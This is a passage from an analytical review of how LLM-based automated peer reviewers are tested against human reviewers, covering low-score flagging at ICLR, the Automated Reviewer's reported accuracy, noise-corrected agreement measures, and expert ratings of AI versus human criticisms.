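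The baseline for the 90% is the 50% of the whole sample that ICLR rejected. Georgantas adjusts the 90% to an acceptance rate of 27.4% and gets 95.7%, but that acceptance rate counts withdrawn papers, which the sample excluded. Using the 39% acceptance rate for papers that reached a decision gives about 93%.

Georgantas counts 13,718 ICLR 2026 papers that were neither withdrawn nor rejected without review. On these numbers, the same cut-off would have flagged roughly 3,200 papers, including about 210 that the conference accepted, and missed nearly two thirds of the rejected papers. The estimate of 210 is based on only six accepted papers in the lowest fifth, so the true number could easily be half or twice as large.

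Which papers were flagged also depended a good deal on the model. Only 59% of the papers in GPT-5.4-mini's lowest fifth were in GPT-5.4's lowest fifth too, though both groups consisted mostly of rejected papers.

### A one-paragraph prompt did almost as well

Georgantas also gave GPT-5.4 the same 100 papers with a prompt of about fifty words, asking for an overall score from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of explanation. Its AUC was 0.80, against 0.87 for the full system. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.16). A sample of this size can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.10 or more, so the full system may still be somewhat better.

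This result helps the case for limited use. The rubric is a trade secret, so outsiders can't rebuild AIPR, but anyone with access to the model can run the short prompt, which needs about an eighth as many tokens. The model's ability to pick out rejected papers evidently doesn't depend much on AIPR.

According to Georgantas, AIPR's advantage over the short prompt is stability. When both systems scored ten papers repeatedly, the standard deviation of a paper's score between runs was typically 0.7 points with AIPR and 2.8 points with the short prompt. But AIPR also gives different papers similar scores. With a pass mark of 60, which Georgantas had fixed in advance, AIPR would have accepted almost every paper, for a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with 72% for the short prompt. A system that gave every paper 70 would be perfectly stable but useless, so a fair comparison would consider each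 system's variation between runs relative to the spread of its scores across papers.

### Three model families, and the top of the range

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) compared models from three companies on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. They matched 100 orals by topic with 100 posters and 100 rejected papers. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each reviewed every paper once, using the same instructions and ICLR's rating scale.

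GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude each had a median of 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. Gemini gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which on ICLR's scale means a good paper that should be accepted. A conference that flagged every paper rated below 6 would therefore get very different lists from different models, and would need a separate cut-off for each. The published test statistics fit a sample of about 150 papers better than the stated 300, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact strength.

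The human ratings separated orals from posters, with medians of 6.5 and 5.33, but none of the models' ratings did. This comparison favours the humans, because their figure is an average over a panel while each model gave a single rating on a coarse scale, and because the people who chose the orals could see the human ratings. Georgantas found a similar weakness in AIPR, whose scores had a rank correlation with the mean ratings of 0.29 among rejected papers but only 0.11 among accepted ones.

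Human committees also have trouble identifying the best papers. The 2021 NeurIPS committees' picks for talks and spotlights barely overlapped. They agreed much more often on which papers to reject. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time, but when one accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. Cortes and Lawrence, who also looked at later citations, concluded that reviewing in 2014 was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

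A conference that rejects three papers in four will repeat most of its rejections even if it decides at random, so the 2021 percentages don't show that reviewers are especially good at spotting weak work. The earlier bell-curve calculation assumes that reviewers are equally noisy at both ends of the range, and still gives about 14% for rejected papers, close to the observed figure.

The cause of the asymmetry doesn't matter for flagging, though. A conference needs to know how often a low-rated paper would be accepted with different reviewers, and the same calculation gives about 3% for papers in one committee's lowest fifth. Mean ratings are a much more reliable target for these papers than for those near the acceptance line.

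### Models that overrate weak papers

The flag can work only if the model gives weak papers low scores, and many models have not done so. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, review several hundred ICLR 2025 papers. It rated almost all of them between 6 and 7, regardless of what the human reviewers thought. Its ratings were most inflated for the weakest papers, which are the ones a flag should catch.

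Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers and found that most were too generous, especially with weaker submissions. On the ICLR 2025 papers, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rated papers an average of 1.81 points higher than the human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. A model that overrates every paper by the same amount could still flag the lowest fifth correctly, because the order of the papers stays the same. Overrating weak papers more than strong ones does more damage, because it moves the weak papers up among the better ones.

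The successful tests therefore support particular models used in particular ways. Georgantas likewise concludes from the work of Li and colleagues that testers should measure a low-score flag directly. At least one other system has produced a result like Georgantas's. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that AI scores on AiraXiv, an open-access platform for papers by people and AI systems, separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.78.

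### Good papers among the flagged ones

Georgantas does not claim that AIPR's scores predict acceptance, rank strong papers or replace a reviewer. The study covers one conference in one field, and "weak" means weak for an ICLR submission. Georgantas's conditions for deploying AIPR are that a person is accountable for every decision, the conference keeps a record of the scores, and authors know about the automated help.

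The main objection is that a flag will also catch good papers, and that these may be the unusual ones. A model that scores papers by a field's habits can rate a paper that breaks with them as badly motivated or poorly supported. The test can't rule this out, because flagging a good paper that ICLR wrongly rejected counts as a success. AIPR also gave two of the orals lower scores than their reception would suggest, because of overstated theoretical claims. Reviewers had noticed similar faults and forgiven them. One called the theory "a bit specious" and still gave the paper a 10. Those two papers scored 74 and 75, above the lowest fifth, but they show that the system can underrate a strong idea with a real flaw.

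Georgantas replies that a mistaken flag only leads to a second look, because a human still makes the decision. By this reasoning, giving a weak paper a high score is the more dangerous error. AIPR gave a 77 to one rejected paper that reads well, though its reviewers saw little new in it. AIPR also cannot run an experiment or rederive a proof, so it will miss some serious faults.

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish research funder, already uses this kind of check for grant applications. *AI assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024) describes the foundation's decision to adopt AI prescreening, the safeguards, and work on a way for excluded applicants to seek redress. In the 2025 round, according to the news story *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, algorithms trained on earlier successful applications marked 122 of 714 proposals as having a low chance of success. Two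 human reviewers checked these and kept 46 in the competition.

The two reviewers were clearly willing to overrule the machine. They rescued 46 of the proposals it flagged (38%), which would otherwise have been eliminated based on its output alone. Rescuing that many also means the check took real work. The reviewers could be wrong as well, so these figures don't show how many of the 46 deserved funding.

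The reply is weaker if the score influences the person who takes the second look. Georgantas argues for a stable single number partly because readers focus on a number and underweight the uncertainty around it. But a reviewer who focuses on a low score is less likely to rescue a good paper. Georgantas did not measure whether the scores improve reviewers' decisions. A trial could do so by flagging only some low-scoring papers and comparing what happens to the flagged and unflagged ones.

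It is also unclear what a second look means at a conference where every paper already has at least three reviewers. If each flagged paper gets an extra reader, reviewers have more work, about 3,200 additional readings at ICLR 2026. If flagged papers get less attention than other papers, the conference saves time, but the good papers among them lose the protection that a second look was supposed to give them.

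Some organisers have been more cautious than this view requires, and others less. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review an AI review with no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research led by AI systems, three language models scored 253 papers, and only the 79 with the highest scores went to a human expert (*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, 2025). No expert assessed the lower-scoring papers, so the defence that a human takes a second look does not apply there.

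In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) propose something similar for large conferences: an optional AI gate that turns back about a fifth of submissions for unclear writing or basic errors before any person reads them. In their simulation, the gate cuts expert time from 3.8 to 3.4 hours per submission. They had no measurement of how well such a gate would judge papers, so they assumed it would be as noisy as one human review.

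Under that assumption, a gate that rejected the lowest-scoring fifth of papers would lose about 2% of the best tenth, or some 40 papers at a conference the size of ICLR 2026. This calculation is not in their paper, and it assumes the gate's errors are random. If the model regularly marks down one kind of unusual work, most of the good papers lost would be of that kind, and no human reader would see them to notice the pattern.

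## The view that matching human agreement is enough

Some developers claim that their automated reviewers can do more than flag weak papers. They point out that human reviewers often disagree with each other, so a machine can disagree with them too and still be as good as they are. They argue that an automated reviewer is good enough if it agrees with a human reviewer as often as a second human does.

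This standard is appealing partly because it seems to account for noise. Random disagreement among reviewers lowers both the machine's agreement with them and their agreement with each other, so a tester can compare the two figures without estimating a noise ceiling or deciding which papers are actually good. The standard also fits how conferences work, since programme chairs largely treat qualified reviewers as interchangeable.

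### The Automated Reviewer

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature in March. They built The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. To score those papers cheaply, they also built the Automated Reviewer, which they tested on ICLR papers by human authors. Sakana AI, where several of them work, announced that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance".

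The Automated Reviewer uses o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model receives the text of a paper and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, and returns aspect scores, an overall rating from 1 to 10, strengths, weaknesses and an accept/reject verdict. It does this five times with the same prompt. The same model is then instructed to act as an area chair and combines the five reviews into a meta-review with a final verdict.

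Lu and colleagues compared these verdicts with ICLR's decisions on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. They also used papers from 2025, after the model's training data end, so that the model could not have memorised the decisions. For a human baseline, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, taking one committee's decisions as the right answers and checking how well the other committee matched them.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC | F1 | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted |
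|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| **ICLR 2017–2024** | | | | | | |
| Automated Reviewer | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| Always reject | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random decision | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| **ICLR 2025** | | | | | | |
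| Automated Reviewer | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Always reject | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random decision | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The Automated Reviewer equals or beats the human committees on balanced accuracy and has a clearly higher F1. Its balanced accuracy is three points lower on the 2025 papers, perhaps because the model had memorised some of the older decisions, but still matches the human figure.

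*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a preprint of the same study, reports a further test on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. For 2025, the humans' accuracy was 0.663 and the machine's was 0.660 (p = 0.92). A high p-value alone doesn't prove that the two are equal, but the samples were large enough to limit the true difference to about 5 or 6 percentage points either way.

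The AUC column adds little to the balanced accuracy column. The two measures are equal when computed from yes/no verdicts, and here they agree to within 0.01 for both the committees and the Automated Reviewer. The AUC was therefore probably computed from the verdicts, so the table gives almost no evidence of how well the Automated Reviewer's scores rank papers. Lu and colleagues nevertheless use those scores to compare versions of The AI Scientist, and Sakana AI says the reviewer is as reliable as humans at providing review scores.

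### Why the machine's F1 is higher

The human and machine figures come from samples with different shares of accepted papers. The human row leaves out withdrawn papers. Of the rest, Yamada and colleagues report that both committees accepted 99, only the first accepted 107, only the second accepted 96, and both rejected 462. The first committee, whose decisions are treated as correct, accepted 27% of these papers. The experiment's average of about 23% includes withdrawn papers. In the ICLR samples, the share was about 35% for the older papers and 44% for 2025.

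F1 goes up with the share of accepted papers even if the reviewer gets no better. A reviewer that accepts everything finds all the accepted papers, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of accepted papers, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

| | Share accepted | F1 of accepting everything | Reported F1 | F1 if 27% were accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 27% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
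| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 44% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

With withdrawn papers counted as rejections, accepting every paper would score only 0.37 on the human data. The last column is a new calculation that applies the machine's two error rates to a sample with the human acceptance rate. This shrinks the machine's lead for 2025 from 0.18 to 0.02, so the difference in acceptance rates explains most of the original lead. Yamada and colleagues report that the original lead is statistically significant, but also say that differences between the two sets of papers could explain it.

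Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight however many there are of each. But it hides a large difference in the kinds of mistakes made. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers and rejected 17% of the accepted ones, while the human committees accepted 17% of the rejected papers and rejected 52% of the accepted ones. The Automated Reviewer separates the papers about as well as the committees do, but it is far more lenient. At a conference that accepts 27% of papers, it would accept about 60%, and its decisions would match the conference's 57% of the time, compared with 73% for a second committee.

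### Replies on behalf of the Automated Reviewer

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, but say it is the only possible one. ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions, and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment with duplicate committees. This is a fair defence of using the two datasets together, but it doesn't justify comparing F1 scores without adjusting for the acceptance rates.

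The leniency is also easy to change. In a smaller test on older papers, Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject when uncertain. It then accepted 18% of the papers that humans had rejected, down from 45%, and rejected 41% of those that humans had accepted, up from 15%. Its accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.74, about the same as the human committees'. They kept the original prompt because they saw no meaningful overall improvement, but a conference that wanted a stricter automated reviewer could probably have one. The exact figures are less certain, since the final five-review version had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in the same small test but only 0.69 on the full set of older papers.

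The comparison favours the humans in two other ways. The human row describes whole committees, with several reviewers, an area chair and a response from the authors, while the machine saw only the paper's text. Matching a committee is a stronger result than matching one reviewer.

The ICLR papers may also have been harder to judge. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,943 withdrawn papers among 11,670 at ICLR 2025, or 25%, compared with 13% in the NeurIPS experiment. Withdrawn papers are mostly weak, so removing more of them leaves the rest closer together in quality.

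### One machine and two humans on the same papers

A tester can avoid most of these problems by comparing automated and human reviewers on the same papers. Jiang and Ng do this in *Tech Overview* for a free website that reviews papers for their authors. The system converts the PDF to text, searches for related work, downloads and summarises the most relevant papers, and writes a review.

The system rates a paper on seven qualities, including originality, soundness of the experiments and clarity. Jiang and Ng sampled 300 papers from ICLR 2025 and dropped three withdrawn ones that had no ratings. They used 150 papers to fit a linear formula that turns the seven ratings into one score, and tested it on the other 147. The rank correlation was 0.42 between the system's score and one human's rating, and 0.41 between two humans' ratings. Jiang and Ng conclude that the system is approaching human-level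 performance.

Dividing these figures by the noise ceiling for a single human rating corrects them for noise. This calculation isn't in their report. The ceiling is √ρ₁, where ρ₁ is the reliability of one reviewer. Here ρ₁ is 0.41, so the ceiling is 0.64.

| | Correlation with reviewers' shared judgement |
|---|---|
| Machine | 0.42/0.64 = 0.66 |
| One human reviewer | 0.64 |
| Mean of two human reviewers | 0.76 |
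| Mean of four human reviewers | 0.86 |

The automated reviewer is about as good as one human reviewer and clearly worse than a panel of four. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 147 papers. The 95% interval around 0.42 runs from about 0.28 to 0.54, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.85.

Defenders can reply that 0.41 is too high a bar, because the human ratings were recorded after discussion, when reviewers had seen each other's scores and the machine had not. A rough correction for the effect of discussion, the same one used for the ICLR noise ceiling, gives 0.68 for the machine, 0.59 for one reviewer and 0.82 for a panel of four. The machine would then do almost as well as two reviewers averaged together, but still not as well as the panel.

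Jiang and Ng also tested how well the scores predict acceptance. The AUC was 0.75 for the machine and 0.84 for one human reviewer, but they warn that the comparison favors the human reviewer, because ICLR based its decisions partly on that reviewer's score.

The human reviewer's apparent lead over the automated reviewer is about what one would expect from the human's rating counting toward the decision. Suppose that ratings are normally distributed, that every paper has four reviewers whose ratings correlate at 0.41, and that ICLR accepts the 32% of papers with the highest mean ratings. A reviewer whose own rating is part of the mean would then have an AUC of about 0.86. An equally good reviewer from outside the panel would have an AUC of about 0.76, almost the same as the automated reviewer's.

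### How high the human bar is

The same formula gives the general requirement for meeting the human standard. If the machine's correlation with reviewers' shared judgement is *r*, its correlation with one human is *r*√ρ₁. Two humans correlate at ρ₁, so the machine matches them when *r* = √ρ₁. In Jiang and Ng's sample, the ceiling of 0.64 is far above the 0.41 between two humans, so we can hold a machine to a higher standard than human-level agreement even when individual human ratings are the only data.

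Matching human agreement also becomes easier when human reviewers are noisier. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between reviewers of the same paper across ICLR 2026, using ratings from before the discussion. A machine whose scores correlate at 0.5 with reviewers' shared judgement would have an expected correlation with one human of 0.32 in Jiang and Ng's sample, below the 0.41 between humans. At ICLR 2026, the same machine's expected correlation would be 0.21, above the 0.18 between humans.

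In a sample of 60 papers from ICLR 2026, human ratings correlated with each other at 0.14. The correlation with a human rating was 0.26 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sample is too small to rank either model against the humans with much confidence.

The machine and the human must also be compared with the same target. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the preprint that first presented the system, tested an earlier reviewer based on GPT-4o on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. It suggests that the machine agrees better with the average human score than individual humans agree with each other. But an average is easier to agree with than a single rating because it is less noisy. Human reviewers also agree better with the average than with each other. At ICLR 2025, one reviewer's rating correlates at about 0.44 with the average of the others, while two individual ratings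 correlate at 0.33.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) compares the scores of a machine and a held-out human with the same average of the remaining reviewers' scores, for 504 ICLR 2026 papers. The measure is 1 minus the distance between the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, above the held-out human's 0.835, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored below the human, at 0.811 and 0.791.

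This measure has a different weakness, which is that a machine can do well on it by staying close to the average. If ratings follow a bell curve, three reviewers remain after one is held out, and two reviewers of a paper correlate at between 0.18 and 0.33, then a machine that gave every paper the same average score would get 0.87 to 0.89. This estimate, which isn't in the paper, means that a result of 0.882 could come from a machine that never read the papers. Claude's scores do contain some information, since they predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71, but the comparison with the held-out human isn't good evidence of that.

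### Many machine reviewers against one human

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) report that an automated reviewer matched accept/reject decisions almost as often as human reviewers did. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, several reviewing personas, such as a theorist, an empiricist and a teacher who cares about clarity. A meta-reviewer based on the same model then combined the reviews and checked their claims against the paper. Its verdicts matched ICLR's decisions on 81.8% of 1,963 papers from 2025, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

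The sample makes the task easier than it would be at a real conference because it has relatively few papers near the acceptance line, where reviewers disagree most. It includes all 213 orals and 380 spotlights but only 300 of the 3,115 posters, so orals and spotlights make up two thirds of the accepted papers instead of about a sixth. The rejected group includes 500 withdrawn papers and all 70 that ICLR rejected without a full review.

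Defenders can answer that the human reviewers judged the same easy papers. The reviewers' ratings had also influenced the decisions, which gave them the advantage that Jiang and Ng describe. The two-point gap may therefore understate how good the machine is.

But the 81.8% comes from combining many machine reviews, while the human figure is for individuals. The theorist, the empiricist and the teacher each scored between 68% and 72% on their own. Accuracy also depended heavily on which reviews the meta-reviewer combined. It was 74.8% with the three best personas, 61.2% when Sahu and colleagues added the basic reviewer, and 81.8% with all of them. Because accuracy varied so much, the best result may not carry over to another year or model.

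Direct agreement between machine and human reviewers was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.1 to 0.2. A machine reviewer can evidently match the conference's decisions about as often as a human does without agreeing much with individual reviewers.

### Adding a machine to a human panel

Żurawicki and colleagues took 500 papers each from ICLR and NeurIPS, 100 for every year from 2021 to 2025, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. They added one machine rating to each paper's human ratings and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Adding another typical human's rating would leave alpha roughly unchanged, so a rise means the machine agrees with the humans better than they agree with each other.

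| Panel | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| With GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| With OpenReviewer | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| With Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| With Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| With DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 passes this test, and OpenReviewer, a smaller model trained specifically to write reviews, comes close. Because a machine supplies only one of about five ratings, the small rise with GPT-5 implies a somewhat larger difference in agreement. The rise implies that GPT-5's agreement with a human is roughly 0.38 at ICLR and 0.30 at NeurIPS, compared with 0.34 and 0.24 between humans.

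The advantage varies from year to year. At ICLR it shrank from 0.023 in 2021 to 0.004 in 2025, the year whose reviews are least likely to be in GPT-5's training data. At NeurIPS, two thirds of the total gain comes from 2022, when the human reviewers agreed unusually little. With only 100 papers a year, some of this variation is probably due to chance.

A machine can also come close to human agreement without being a dependable reviewer. Żurawicki and colleagues ran each model with two prompts and compared the ratings. For GPT-5, the alpha between them was 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers. For every other model it was near zero or negative, including OpenReviewer, which had nearly matched human agreement. Alpha also falls if one prompt raises all the ratings, so this doesn't prove that the models ranked the papers differently. But testing a model with one prompt isn't enough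 to show that its ratings are dependable with another. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez likewise recommend testing a machine's stability and its use of the rating scale, and warn against treating its ratings as interchangeable with human ones.

Consistency is a separate defence. *APRES* (2026) finds that different language models can disagree in their decisions on a smaller share of papers than the NeurIPS committees, which disagreed on 23%. But this agreement, like the stability of AIPR's scores, is not evidence that the decisions are good.

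### One seat or the whole panel

If a machine is as good as one reviewer, a conference could use it in place of one of the four reviewers on a panel. With Jiang and Ng's figures, the mean score of three humans and the machine would correlate with the shared judgement at about 0.86, the same as the mean score of four humans. Keeping all four humans and adding the machine would raise the correlation to 0.88. Both results assume the machine's mistakes are independent of the humans'.

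Replacing the whole panel, however, would lower the correlation from 0.86 to 0.66, because a panel gets much of its accuracy from averaging. Sahu et al. and Żurawicki et al. report some of the results most favourable to machines, but both recommend using machines alongside human reviewers rather than in place of them.

A defender might propose replacing the panel with an average of several machine reviews. Averaging removes the randomness between runs, but the Automated Reviewer already combines five reviews to get the 0.66 in its table. More runs would help only if they made different mistakes. Better models are more promising, since o4-mini and GPT-5 both date from 2025. But a test against a single human reviewer would measure their progress poorly, because a model as good as one reviewer and a model as good as four would both pass.

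## The view that agreement with scores is the wrong test

Whether an automated reviewer is judged on flagging weak papers or on matching a second human reviewer, the standard is agreement with human ratings. Critics reject this standard because they think a review is useful for the problems it finds in a paper. They argue that testers should instead check whether those problems are real and whether they matter.

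One argument for this view is that a model can reach the right score for bad reasons. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reviews can make the same recommendation while finding entirely different problems. Suppose a panel gives a paper a 4 because its main experiment lacks a control, and a model gives it a 4 because it misread a table. On a test of scores this is a perfect match, but the model's review would only mislead the authors.

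The usual test also penalises an automated reviewer for correctly disagreeing with the panel. If the panel misses a mistake in a proof and gives the paper a 7, the test counts an automated reviewer that finds the mistake and gives a 2 as five points off.

Testing for agreement with scores could rank a machine that reproduces reviewers' mistakes far above one that rates quality perfectly. Suppose reviewers' shared judgement correlates at 0.7 with a paper's real quality (an invented figure), and the rest of the variation in ratings is unrelated to quality. The noise ceiling for ICLR 2025 was 0.815. A machine that rated every paper's real quality perfectly would then correlate with the mean ratings at 0.7 × 0.815 = 0.57, while one that reproduced the reviewers' shared judgement, including its mistakes, would reach 0.815.

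Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *PaperCritic* about how developers train automated reviewers. Most methods reward a model for writing reviews and giving scores as humans do, which the paper calls imitation.

Defenders of scores can reply that an automated reviewer that disagrees with the panel is usually wrong. To answer them, the critics need another way to tell a reviewer's good criticisms from its bad ones.

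### Scientists rate individual criticisms

Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to do this for 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, most of them from Nature Communications. They chose papers whose reviews were public and whose authors had posted the pre-review version. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed that version too. The models could open the paper's supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine.

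Scientists from the matching subfields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and the weakest human review of each paper.

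| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Weakest human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

A criticism counts in the last column if it is correct, has the top rating for significance and comes with enough evidence. GPT-5.2 beat the best human on this measure (p = 0.009), and the other two models roughly matched the best human. The models made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important.

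Kim and colleagues consider the limit of five criticisms a stricter test for the models. But the limit probably helped the models on this measure, because a reviewer who can make only five points will leave out the weaker ones. The totals look quite different from the percentages, because the scientists gave 544 ratings of "good on all three" to criticisms by the best humans and 259 to criticisms by GPT-5.2. An author who could keep only one review would get about twice as many good points from the best human as from GPT-5.2.

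A higher limit might close much of that gap. In a version of the test with a language model as the rater, GPT-5.4 made 3.6 criticisms per paper with a limit of five and 7.4 with a limit of fifteen, with no drop in quality.

The scientists also compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases, and at least as good as the weakest in 73.4%.

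### What the humans had missed

On average, an AI review contained 27.1% of the criticisms in a human review, and a second human review contained 25.8% of them. Three AI reviews together criticised 83.0% of the parts of the paper that a human reviewer had criticised, but made only 46.3% of that reviewer's criticisms. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and its results agreed with manual labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs.

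Human reviewers also rarely made the same criticisms as each other. A criticism from one human review matches a criticism from another human review of the same paper only 3.4% of the time. The figure is 5.1% for a human and an AI review, and 20.9% for two AI reviews.

The critics' best evidence is the 26.0% of AI criticisms that no human reviewer had made. The scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct, close to the 84.4% for the other AI criticisms, and 48.1% as good on all three counts. An AI reviewer would get no credit for these criticisms under a test that only checks whether they match the humans'.

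The scientists' written comments also describe faults that a score would not show. The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was that a model lacked knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce its results. The scientist who rated this criticism explained that researchers at CERN keep such details internal and that nobody expects them to be published.

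In another 37 comments, scientists complained that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality study had ignored a known bias in climate models, and the scientist replied with the line numbers where the paper corrected for it.

The models did well at tedious checks. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. The scientist was impressed, and admitted that checking code takes too long to do regularly.

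### Paid experts against Claude

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human reviews. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they send it to a journal. Experts in the field choose the reviewers, who are well paid and don't know whose paper they are reading. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The study used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews.

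In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions, one with only the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers and the other with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the AI review with the human one, both overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

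King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. In the overall comparison, it won all 132 pairs that had a consistent winner, although one figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out this mismatch, which the paper does not explain.

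The judge was itself a language model, and such models may rate each other's writing more highly, so King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead, both in this test and when the two reviews were of similar length. Three former journal editors, who did not know that an AI had written one review in each pair, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

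The editors' judgements are reassuring about the AI judge, but they cover only ten pairs of reviews. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell how convincing a criticism sounded but not whether it was true. GPT-5.5 also made its overall choice from the reviews alone. When it was given the manuscript too, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. A separate audit found that the rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of the rate in the human ones.

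Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further objections from researchers who read the paper's appendix. They say that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model generated the criteria for comparing reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. But King and Worthington say their sample ranges from statistical work to purely qualitative studies, and Dolan describes the seven areas as rapidPeer's own.

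Erz also finds a success rate of almost 100% suspicious. It is far above the 73.4% of cases in which Kim and colleagues' scientists judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the weakest human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model, which may explain part of the difference. The judges also differed, since Kim's were specialists who had to check each criticism against the paper, and they caught mistakes that someone reading only the reviews would miss. This makes the direction of King and Worthington's result more believable than its size.

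King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### The survey at AAAI-26

The AI reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference, the largest trial so far, did not include scores, so Biswas and colleagues asked authors, reviewers and chairs what they thought of the reviews. They received 5,834 responses, each about one human or AI review, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

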